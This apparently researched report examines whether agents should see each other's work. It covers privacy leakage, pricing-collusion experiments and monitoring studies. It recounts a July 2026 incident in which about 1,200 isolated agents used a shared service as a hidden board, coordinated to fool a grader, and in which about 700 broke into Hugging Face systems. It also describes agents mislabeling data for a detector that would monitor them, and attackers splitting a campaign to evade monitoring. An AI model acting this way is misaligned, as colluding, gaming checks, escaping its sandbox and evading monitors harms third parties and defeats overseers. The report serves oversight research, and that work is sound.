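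A "leak" here means that an agent shared more than the task required, even if nobody unauthorized read it. The single agent had no colleague to write to, so it could leak only in its answer. The rates also vary a lot with the setup. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks without attacks, messages leaked in 28–35% of runs. The models date from 2024, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leaked through messages in 28.1% of runs and through answers in 3.3%.

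Filters on final answers did not reduce leaks in the messages between agents. In a test of 120 scenarios, filtering the messages and memory directly cut leaks there from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. A filter that only searches for account numbers or exact phrases would probably do worse, because 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues detected were paraphrases.

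Gupta and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in a setting closer to the example company. In each of their 265 scenarios, several employees share one system of agents, which has to assign work, schedule meetings or make a similar decision. Every scenario can be solved correctly without revealing anything improper. The table gives averages across eight models, all of which had strong instructions to protect privacy.

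| Arrangement | Improper facts passed on | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the information | 36.8% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| An agent for each employee, linked by a coordinator | 26.4% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| An agent for each employee, messaging directly | 19.0% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

Separating the information roughly halved the improper sharing, but the agents then missed over 40% of the facts they needed. The leak figures count a fact as leaked if it got out in any of three attempts. Averaged over single attempts, they fall to about 29%, 18% and 12%.

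In one scenario, an employee, Eli, can't attend a meeting on Tuesday because of a cancer treatment. The agent that had all the information included the treatment in its list of relevant facts, although the finished schedule mentioned only a conflict. If agents share their working notes, colleagues can read about the treatment.

Agents were good at leaving out personal details that were irrelevant to the task. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested as a single agent, passed on 0.2% of those details, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed. In a task that involved assigning work, labeling a fact as private lowered leaks only from 18.0% to 16.5%, while supplying a version without the private detail lowered them to 4.9%.

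The closest test of an open default added a shared memory. Sol agents that messaged each other directly gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the needed facts when they had both private memories and a shared one. But the share of restricted facts that reached someone who shouldn't have them rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. The agents leaked fewer restricted facts in messages, but they saved such facts in the shared memory, where everyone could read them.

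*GateMem* (2026) tested whether an assistant can protect information in a memory shared by people with different roles. In its office scenarios, people asked for information they had no right to know, sometimes through indirect questions or false pretexts. GPT-5.4, with the whole history in its context, leaked protected information or failed to refuse in 33.9% of these tests. When it received only selected records and the rules on who could see them, the rate fell to 19.9%. Its success on legitimate questions also fell, from 89.6% to 76.0%, mostly because it saw fewer records.

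### How leaks build up

Even if each agent reveals very little, a chain of agents may reveal more. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured leakage as mutual information, which is how much an agent's output reduces uncertainty about a secret. Suppose *N* agents work in sequence, each with its own secret, and agent *i*'s output reveals at most ε*ᵢ* about that secret. Under their assumptions, the final output reveals at most

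2^(*N*−1)ε₁ + 2^(*N*−2)ε₂ + … + ε*_N*

about all the secrets together. If every agent has the same limit ε, the total is at most (2^*N* − 1)ε, or 3ε for two agents and 31ε for five. The first agent's leak has the largest weight, which suggests putting the strictest controls at the start of the chain.

This is an upper limit, and the measured growth was much slower. In a test on medical questions with a small Llama model, estimated leakage roughly doubled, from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, while the formula would allow a tenfold increase. Training the agents to reveal less reduced the five-agent figure to 0.14, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by about six percentage points. A company that rents its models from a vendor usually can't retrain them this way.

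Restricting what agents know about each other can make it harder to stop someone from combining harmless facts to learn something sensitive. Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios in which one agent questioned several others, each holding one harmless table. They gave the questioner a correct plan for combining the answers, so the results are closer to a worst case than to typical use. Two of the three models tested blocked only 31–39% of the sensitive requests when they simply reasoned step by step.

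Agents that also tried to infer the questioner's intentions blocked 89–97% of sensitive requests, but only 53–62% of harmless ones succeeded. The best balance came from agents that showed each other the questions they had received and the answers they had given, and let any one of them veto a reply. They blocked 86–90% of sensitive requests, and 66–70% of harmless ones succeeded, without the agents having to open their tables to each other. The veto may account for some of the improvement, but an agent that sees only its own questions has little chance of recognizing such a plan.

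### Sorting memories into private and shared

A company could have a model decide which notes everyone may read. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft system that labels each new memory private or public. Agents can retrieve a private memory only when working for the user who owns it. The software enforces this rule, so if a memory is labeled correctly, its privacy doesn't depend on an agent's discretion.

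In a test of five models on 672 invented interactions, the best model, GPT-5.4, chose the right label 96.0% of the time and the weakest 89.5%. If the example company's agents saved 500 notes a day, a 4% error rate would mean 20 wrong labels a day. Some would make harmless notes private, but others would let everyone read secrets. The interactions came from coding, customer support, education and travel planning, so the test doesn't show how well the method would handle personnel files.

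Two labels are also too few for most companies. Notes about Dana's leave should be open to the personnel team, but AIM can only restrict them to one user or open them to everybody. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) found little leakage in its tests of shared memory, but still warns against using shared memory without access controls and a privacy review. It also recommends that a system get people's consent before sharing what it learned from them, and let them inspect and delete that information.

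### Where the law requires separation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what a company does with personal data internally, as well as what it discloses to outsiders. Under Article 5, an organization must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation). It must also limit the data to what those purposes require (data minimization). Processing under the regulation includes retrieving and consulting data, so these rules apply even when a company's agent only opens a sick note.

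Article 25 of the GDPR requires an organization to ensure that, by default, it processes only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This duty covers the data's "accessibility" as well as the amount collected. A company would find it very hard to justify letting its sales agents read sick notes until somebody restricted access. The article doesn't stop agents from sharing product plans or code that contain no personal data. US health privacy law has a similar "minimum necessary" standard, as El Yagoubi and colleagues note.

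Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act also requires brokers and dealers to maintain and enforce written policies designed to prevent the misuse of important information that isn't public. Article 10 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits people from disclosing inside information except in the normal course of their work. Financial firms therefore separate departments with information barriers, such as the Chinese Walls that Brewer and Nash modeled.

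Suppose one of a bank's agents is advising on a secret merger while another helps its traders. Article 9 of the same regulation can protect a bank that trades in the merging companies' shares, if effective internal arrangements ensured that whoever decided to trade didn't have the inside information. The bank would find that much harder to show if its agents could see each other's work by default. The article refers to natural persons, so it is less clear how it applies when an AI agent makes the decision.

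### What it costs to close everything

Much of what agents write contains no secrets. Software agents produce test results and notes on failed approaches, and sales agents produce product comparisons. Hiding all of this from other agents to protect medical and salary records would deprive them of information that could save them work. In arguing for shared memory, Johnson and colleagues say that systems which keep every user's memories separate lose public knowledge that could improve everyone's answers.

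Strict rules can also block people who are entitled to an answer. In *GateMem*'s medical scenarios, adding access rules to the records that GPT-5.4 retrieved cut violations from 25.0% to 10.9%, but also lowered success on legitimate questions from 64.8% to 37.1%. A clinic might accept that loss to protect its patients, but accepting it would make little sense for a list of known software bugs.

If the example company hides only the work of its personnel, payroll and legal teams from other teams, each of those 18 agents' work is hidden from 54 agents. This removes 18 × 54 = 972 reading relations and leaves 2,568, or about 73% of the number that exist when all work is open. Closing every team would leave 8.5%.

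Team boundaries are only a rough guide to what is sensitive, because logs can contain customer data. If a support agent's log also contains a fix that the software team needs, the agent would have to write up the fix separately to share it without the customer data.

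## Does keeping agents apart prevent collusion?

Keeping agents apart makes collusion harder, but agents can collude without exchanging messages, and they sometimes find unplanned ways to communicate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working alone found each other through a service they all used, and about 700 of them attacked another company. The incident is a reason to separate agents whose work should be independent, but it also shows that the separation can fail.

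### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion is cooperation between agents that the people responsible for them do not want. In a company, an agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it might start approving each other's work without reading it. Most experiments study prices instead, because it is easy to measure how far prices rise above the competitive level.

In explicit collusion, agents discuss what they will do. In tacit collusion, they watch and adjust to each other until they all settle on the same strategy, without sending a message. Reid and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In markets with two or three sellers, margins rose about 36%, although the programs, which were not language models, had no way to communicate with each other.

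Agents can also hide signals in their choice of words, or in the size and timing of their bids. Explicit collusion is the easiest kind to detect because an organization can read the messages. But Reid and colleagues warn against training agents to avoid whatever a monitor catches, since they may learn to collude in ways the monitor misses.

Anthropic observed both explicit and tacit collusion in a pricing game. Between three and eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.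 Matching alone doesn't show how high the prices were, though, because sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same.

Economists have a standard explanation for how sellers keep prices high without talking. Suppose *n* sellers charge the same high price and share a total profit of 1 in each round. A seller that charges slightly less takes almost the whole profit until the others notice *k* rounds later and cut their own prices to cost for good. If each seller values the next round's profit at δ times this round's, keeping the high price pays when

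δ^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Three sellers that notice a price cut after one round can sustain tacit collusion only if δ, the weight they give next round's profit relative to this round's, is at least 0.67. If they take five rounds to notice, δ has to be at least 0.92. Tacit collusion is therefore easier when sellers see each other's prices quickly and care about future profits.

Language models seem to reason in a similar way. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which agents kept prices high without being told to collude. The agents wrote about avoiding price wars and seem to have held back from cutting prices partly because they expected retaliation. Small changes to their instructions greatly affected the prices.

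Instructions can also undermine collusion without hiding anything. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a patient agent (δ = 0.95) with one told to care only about immediate profit (δ = 0). The impatient agent planned to undercut its rival, which made high prices harder to sustain. Giving agents different goals is an alternative to separating them, though a company may not want to make its agents short-sighted.

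### What changes when agents see less

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on visibility. It measures prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that earns the sellers the most in total. Agents that could see their rivals' prices and a full record of past rounds ended up with prices close to 1. Hiding the rivals' prices roughly halved the figure, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. The lowest figure, 0.13, came from combining both changes with agents that revised their plans only every 50 rounds and drew each price at random from a range they had chosen. Each result is an average of five runs, which varied widely.

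The information agents received also changed their notes. When agents had full records and could see rivals' prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed how rivals might behave. When they had summaries and couldn't see rivals' prices, only 3–6% did, and agents wrote mostly about which of their own prices had made money. Bichler and colleagues caution that the notes may not reflect the agents' real reasons, but prices changed in line with the notes.

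Hiding prices didn't always restore competition. In one run, two agents with different setups could see each other's prices, and the market price averaged 0.356, just below the maximum of 0.36. In a second run, the researchers hid the rival's price from one agent, and the average fell to 0.26, still about twice the top of the competitive range. That agent had inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. In this market, the cheaper seller gets every customer, so an agent that loses all its sales can tell that a rival has undercut it without seeing the rival's price.

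Sometimes the agents' instructions matter more than what they can see. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents sell identical goods for ten rounds. The agents could send each other short messages, so the experiment did not test tacit collusion alone. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five with that advice plus a patient, long-term personality. Five runs each are too few to rank the three sets of instructions, but they show that collusion is far from certain.

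Training also affects whether agents collude. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Claude models formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help agents resist exploitation by other agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training and some business-specific training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

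The pricing experiments involve competing firms, while agents in one company more often compete for a shared resource. Huang and colleagues also tested that situation, with three agents that each needed 10 hours on one graphics processor when only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent that had just finished a stage of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent moved the third ahead of the second, sometimes describing this as making an ally. When moves were free, the first and third agents tended to use up the cheap hours, and the second couldn't finish. This happened less often when each move cost $80.

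All three agents could see the queue, so reading their private messages would not have been enough to find the alliance. Someone would have had to notice that the same agent kept losing its place. Hiding the queue might have made the alliance harder to form, but agents often need such information to plan their work. Changing the fee reduced the problem while leaving the queue visible.

### How 1,200 isolated agents found each other

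In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, with some of the usual safeguards off to show what the models could do. Each agent had its own sandbox and no approved way to contact the others. But they all got software from the same internal service, and some noticed signs of other agents there and began leaving messages.

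*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

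On the evening of July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for help on a message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

Most of the agents' messages were about solving the tasks properly in the first hours, but by July 10 most were about fooling the program that graded them. One agent gave assignments to hundreds of others, which often passed parts of the work on. Agents also made rules for pausing work and vetoing each other's plans. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the other agents.

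The agents hoped to learn more about the grader from Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. On July 11, one agent reported its first success in getting data out of Hugging Face's servers. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents took part altogether. According to OpenAI, they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

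The figure of over 90% is for the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing. The 700 attackers are a smaller share of all 1,200 agents that used the board, presumably because some stopped running before the attack and others arrived after it died down. Both figures leave out the tens of thousands of agents in the wider test, most of which never used the board.

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test. These tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board. Agents that could work on a task for longer were also more likely to join the board. So most of the agents that found each other had far more time than they could use productively, on problems they couldn't solve.

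Most of the effort was also based on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had found the answers by a method the test did not allow, but they believed the grader would check how they got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they expected, much as the agents in the AI Village had searched for a contact list that o3 had made up.

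OpenAI set the scope of the independent investigation and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so their counts of motives and behavior are approximate.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its testing. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unapproved actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unapproved actions. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, copies of Mythos 5 in separate runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. The foundation considers this incident less serious than OpenAI's, but the incident shows that models from more than one company can behave this way.

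### What separation would have prevented

Keeping the agents effectively apart would probably have prevented an attack on this scale. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with a very long time. Agents passed on stolen credentials and working methods, so each new agent could start from what the others had done.

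Some agents carried on because their peers were doing so, which is direct evidence that misconduct can spread when agents see it. But one of them said it also carried on because its task was impossible, and the report of a first success gave agents a method as well as an example to follow.

An automated review of the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 were responding to an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives. The hope of finding something useful therefore probably mattered more than the example set by other agents. Separation would have helped either way, because it would have blocked the methods and assignments as well as the example.

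Keeping agents apart would not have stopped them from cheating on their own. On May 8, four days before the first known message between agents, an agent in training tried unsuccessfully to break through to the internet because its task depended on files it couldn't reach.

Reading the board also occasionally led agents to hold back. One agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to data. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. A different agent read about the attack, judged it malicious and didn't take part. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely changed what agents did.

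The incident also shows what can happen when an organization relies on separation without checking it. These agents had no formal permission to read each other's work, but about 1,200 of them could read the same board. Counting each reader and each agent it could read as a pair, that makes roughly 1.4 million pairs. As far as Wijk and colleagues understood, the service behind the board was not designed to stop its users from noticing or contacting each other. The service was the kind of shared mechanism that Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about.

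OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 4, heavy use by agents made the service fail. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7. Agents had a new board the next day.

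OpenAI says that the incident response leaders did not yet understand how significant the communication was. The company noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on July 19, about a week after the attack peaked. For most of that time, the agents could see each other's work and nobody was watching the channel they used.

OpenAI still had good reason to restrict communication between the agents, because a test of what one agent can do is useless if agents share answers. But an organization that needs independent work has to test whether its agents can reach each other, including through services that nobody thinks of as communication tools. It also has to treat an unexpected message between agents as a serious warning, even when the message is only a request for a missing file.

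### Would an approved channel have replaced the hidden one?

If agents communicate anyway, it might be safer to give them a channel that people can watch. OpenAI does not consider communication between agents inherently a problem. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, which they can use to divide up a task and exchange information.

But that training may have contributed to the incident. OpenAI reviewed its records and found rare cases in which agents had improvised communication channels during training while the official tool was switched off. Training then reinforced the behavior. OpenAI believes that the agents had learned from using the tool that working with other agents was useful, and then did so without permission. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly steady, but more serious cases, such as sharing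 data that agents should not have shared, rose sharply.

So giving agents an approved channel in one setting may teach them to look for channels in others. But these agents had no approved channel at the time, so the finding doesn't show whether they would have ignored one.

Some details of the July incident suggest that an approved channel might have attracted at least part of the traffic. During these tests, agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one. The main board overtook it within hours, and OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the agents' unapproved communication through that service. Agents seem to have gone where they could find other agents. The first message on the main board was a request for help with an impossible task. A person reading an approved channel could have answered that request.

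The agents inclined to cheat had less reason to use an approved channel. They often discussed how to avoid automated checks, but Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they were trying to hide from people. If they had thought the grader could read an approved channel, they would probably have discussed cheating elsewhere.

The closest experiment is in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025). Five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions, another agent read the sellers' messages, and the sellers had been told that they could lose their licenses for colluding. In others, the chief executive sent a message threatening to shut down sellers that didn't keep their profit margins healthy.

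| Conditions for sellers | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 |
| Unmonitored messages | $90.52 |
| Monitored messages | $86.24 |
| Unmonitored messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Monitored messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.16 |

Without pressure, prices were slightly lower with a monitored channel than with no channel. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that a company may not have to choose between banning messages and accepting collusion. Under pressure, monitoring made almost no difference. Some of the increase may not be collusion, because the sellers may have refused to lower their prices with or without an agreement.

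The experiment tested a restriction as well as monitoring. If the monitor found clear collusion, the sellers could send no more than five characters at a time. Some still tried to coordinate with single symbols, such as an arrow for lowering prices. One seller also planned a message to appear open to sharing information without suggesting price fixing. The sellers had no hidden channel to move to, so the results can't show whether having a monitored channel would have kept them from using a hidden one.

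In other experiments, agents with a private channel used it to collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), two players in a bluffing game shared a secret channel. They exchanged 1,869 messages through it over 31 games, and in every game they made pacts and planned to target the other players. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game could see each other's public listings but still used their private channel to agree on prices. Giving agents a public place to share information is therefore unlikely to prevent collusion when a private one offers them an advantage.

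Reading an approved channel can also mislead an organization about how much harm collusion is doing. *Colosseum* (2026) compares what agents discuss with how far their actions depart from the team's goal. It calls attempts to collude that have little effect on the result "collusion-on-paper". A monitor that reads only messages would count these attempts and miss tacit collusion, so the organization also needs to check outcomes such as prices or repeated approvals of bad work.

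A way for agents to contact people might have helped more in July than a channel between agents. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which one did. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead. A simple way to report an impossible task or a suspicious message would have removed the second obstacle, though agents would also have needed instructions to use it.

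None of these experiments answers the question directly. A better test would give agents some impossible tasks, provide an approved channel to only half of the agents, and count how many in each half use an unapproved one. Until someone runs such a test, an organization that opens an approved channel should still look for hidden ones.

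## Do people supervise agents better when the agents can see each other?

People supervise agents better when they can see more of the agents' work, but there is little evidence that the agents also need to see each other's work. There are three main arguments that openness helps supervision: a shared workspace gives people one readable record instead of many fragments, agents will notice and report each other's faults, and people can watch the whole group as well as its members. Only the argument about reporting requires agents to read each other's work. A company can keep a single record and watch the whole group by letting overseers see all the agents' work, while each agent sees only its own task.

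### Tracing a failure to its cause

If one agent working alone makes a mistake, its log usually contains most of what an investigator needs. In a team, the evidence is spread across several agents' contexts. Reid and colleagues describe three ways an investigation can then fail. The record may have gaps. It may be complete but leave the decisive step hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm, so an investigator can only attribute it to the group.

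*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested how much complete records help automated methods diagnose 220 failures from three agent systems. With full records, the methods named the responsible agent 65.9% of the time and the decisive step 30.3% of the time. With records of the agents' outputs alone, the rates were about 54% and 17%, calculated from the paper's reported relative gains of 22% and 76%. Complete records clearly help, but the methods still picked the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time.

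Some of those wrong answers may have been reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects to tests that accept only one cause for each failure. If a personnel agent writes down an old salary and the payroll agent pays it without checking, an investigator could fairly blame either agent.

The layout of a record matters as well as its completeness. According to *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), people who debug agent systems use software that arranges the steps in a tree they can filter and expand, rather than reading a raw log from top to bottom. Reid and colleagues also suggest a diagram of how information moves between agents and a standard form for every handoff that lists the sender, the receiver, the task and its purpose. These tools are for people and work whether or not the agents can read each other's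 logs.

Letting agents see each other's work can still improve the record, because agents that share a workspace write down things they would otherwise keep in their own contexts. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues reconstructed events largely by matching messages on the OpenAI agents' board to the agents that wrote and read them. But the agents had written for each other, in strings of abbreviations that were hard to interpret without a lot of context. Any agent could also post under any name, and one accidentally posted as another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but they signed only 429 of more than 63,000. A company that used such a board as its main record would often be unsure which agent had written a message.

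### Whether agents report each other

An agent can report another agent's misconduct only if it can see some sign of it, but visibility alone may achieve very little.

*When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents tell their user about a message meant for another AI. Each agent looked up a fact on a simulated public board, such as the status of a reservation. The page often also contained a message from one AI to another. A harmful message might ask the other AI to cancel the reservation and hide the change, while a harmless one might ask it to leave the reservation alone. Some messages used ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet.

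In half of the sessions, the user's request ended with "Tell me if you encounter messages addressed to other AI agents." The table shows how many of the 128 agents in each case told the user about the message and recognized that it was for another AI.

| Message | No instruction to report | Instruction to report |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain text | 16 | 127 |
| Harmless, plain text | 2 | 116 |
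| Harmful, encoded | 0 | 70 |
| Harmless, encoded | 2 | 70 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 16 unprompted reports of harmful messages in plain text, while the other three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, made none. When instructed to report harmful messages, Sol reported every encoded one. Claude reported few of them, but its provider's filter had blocked most of those sessions.

Agents sometimes understood a message without telling their users, as Guey and colleagues found in 11 plain-text cases. The agents also rarely followed the harmful messages, and only 6 of 512 sessions had harmful outcomes. An agent that ignores an attack without reporting it behaves safely, but nobody learns of the attack, and the next agent to read the page may be easier to fool.

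One sentence of instruction therefore made far more difference than being able to see the message, which every agent in the table could do. However, the test was easy, because the messages came from strangers and the agent lost nothing by reporting them. The OpenAI agents in July had been helping each other for days, and none of them alerted a person.

Agents may also shield someone when they report. In *SurvAIval* (2026), agents labeled transcripts to train a deception detector. They mislabeled deceptive transcripts 21% of the time when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and 7% when it would monitor a peer or a human employee. This is a reason to trust an agent's report on a colleague more than its report on itself. But if one detector monitors all 60 agents in a company, any of them that labels the training data has a stake in the result. The company should give the labeling to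 a model the detector won't monitor.

Other evidence suggests that agents' reports about themselves are unreliable. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that when two agents made a decision together, their accounts of who was responsible had little to do with how much each had compromised. If two agents cause a failure together, asking them who was at fault may therefore tell an investigator very little.

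### Harm divided among agents

A person or program that checks agents one at a time can miss harm that several agents cause together. Suppose one agent adds a new supplier to a company's records, another raises the supplier's payment limit, and a third pays an invoice just below that limit. Each action looks routine on its own, but someone who sees all three might ask whether the supplier exists.

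In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for an espionage campaign. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking parts, which other Claude agents then carried out. The agents did not refuse their parts, and Anthropic's monitoring did not identify the parts as one campaign.

Some simple arithmetic shows why checking each part more carefully may not be enough. Suppose there is one attack for every 1,000 ordinary projects, and an attack involves six requests, each three times as likely to appear in an attack as in ordinary work. A monitor that sees one request should put the odds of an attack at 3 to 1,000, or about 0.3%. If it sees all six and knows they belong together, the odds become

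3⁶ to 1,000 = 729 to 1,000

which is a probability of about 42%. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each request is separate evidence. If the monitor instead raised an alarm at every request with a 0.3% chance of belonging to an attack, it would raise more than 300 false alarms for each real one.

The monitor therefore needs information about which requests belong together. Reid and colleagues want each running agent to have a separate identity. This would help a company connect the three supplier actions, but an outside attacker could still divide the work among several accounts.

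The Cooperative AI Foundation cites research suggesting that groups of agents can fail even when no one deliberately attacks them. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showed that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each member accepts it. Shen and colleagues found that organizations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. Reid and colleagues therefore want companies to test the whole system of agents, and to do so over many rounds because some failures take time to develop.

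Agents can sometimes recognize a plan that has been split among them if they see more of it. In the experiment by Patil and colleagues, agents that compared the questions they had received were good at refusing to help someone piece together a secret. Comparing notes would have been little use against GTG-1002, because the attackers decided what each of their agents saw. Within a company, a monitor can compare the agents' records without showing them to the agents. People need to see the agents' work themselves to supervise the group, and letting the agents see each other's work may give people an extra chance of a warning.

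### More records than people can read

The more agents a company runs, the less of their work people can read. Reid and colleagues call this "oversight saturation". They warn that overloaded reviewers start to trust the agents too much, approve requests by reflex, and eventually lose the skills to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before a serious mistake gets through.

In an extreme case of this problem, Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

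AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI raised the usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, which were themselves hard to check.

Some of the AI analysts' mistakes were simple. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More subtly, Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, which the investigators had asked to review the case, suggested that the first might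 have made the behavior sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice Sol lying in its analysis, but they couldn't rule it out. Even so, the investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, preferably one from a different family.

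Letting agents see each other's work can add to this burden. If agents work separately, a reviewer can often judge an agent from its own transcript. In an open workspace, the reviewer has more to consult, but each action also has more possible causes. The July agents had exchanged so many messages that explaining one agent's action could mean finding a message it had read, then the agent that wrote it, and then whatever had prompted that agent.

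Reid and colleagues propose limiting how much each reviewer handles. Suppose each of the company's 60 agents asks for ten approvals an hour, or 600 in total. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request can handle 30 an hour, so the company would need 20 reviewers. If automatic rules dealt with the 95% of requests that were low-risk and reversible, one reviewer could handle the rest. If the queue still grew too long, the company would have to slow the agents down or add reviewers. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent or undo its actions.

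Reid and colleagues suggest checking whether supervision is working by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest giving reviewers a finished job and asking them to explain what happened, why, and where they could have stepped in. This second test addresses what they call "oversight illegibility", where people can read every log entry and still not understand what the group did. A company could use it to find out whether its own staff understand the work better with a shared workspace or with separate logs.

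### What OpenAI plans to monitor

After the July incident, OpenAI decided to give its staff more visibility while isolating its high-risk research agents more strictly. It is expanding automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every workload where a model can use tools. The monitors check for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around security.

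Under the plan, OpenAI also aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers, and on tools to halt all agents of a certain type or on a certain task at once.

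These rules address one of the main failures before the attack, when staff saw agents using a message board and let the test continue. OpenAI is making unauthorized coordination between agents, or between separate runs, a trigger for escalation. It also plans to specify who can decide to pause work or isolate a system.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about finding the board and using it to cheat. But an incident that investigators have already studied is easier to catch than a new one. Reading agents' reasoning is also likely to work less well when a harmful task is split among agents. An agent that believes its subtask is harmless has no bad intention to write down, and if a person or a lead agent assigns the subtask, the agent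 doesn't need an unauthorized channel either.

None of these measures requires agents to read each other's work. OpenAI's plan for catching misconduct relies on monitors and staff, not on agents reporting their peers.

### Whether agents learn what to hide

Agents that can see how their peers are judged might learn to change what they show a judge. The July agents tried together to fool their grader, which gives this objection some support.

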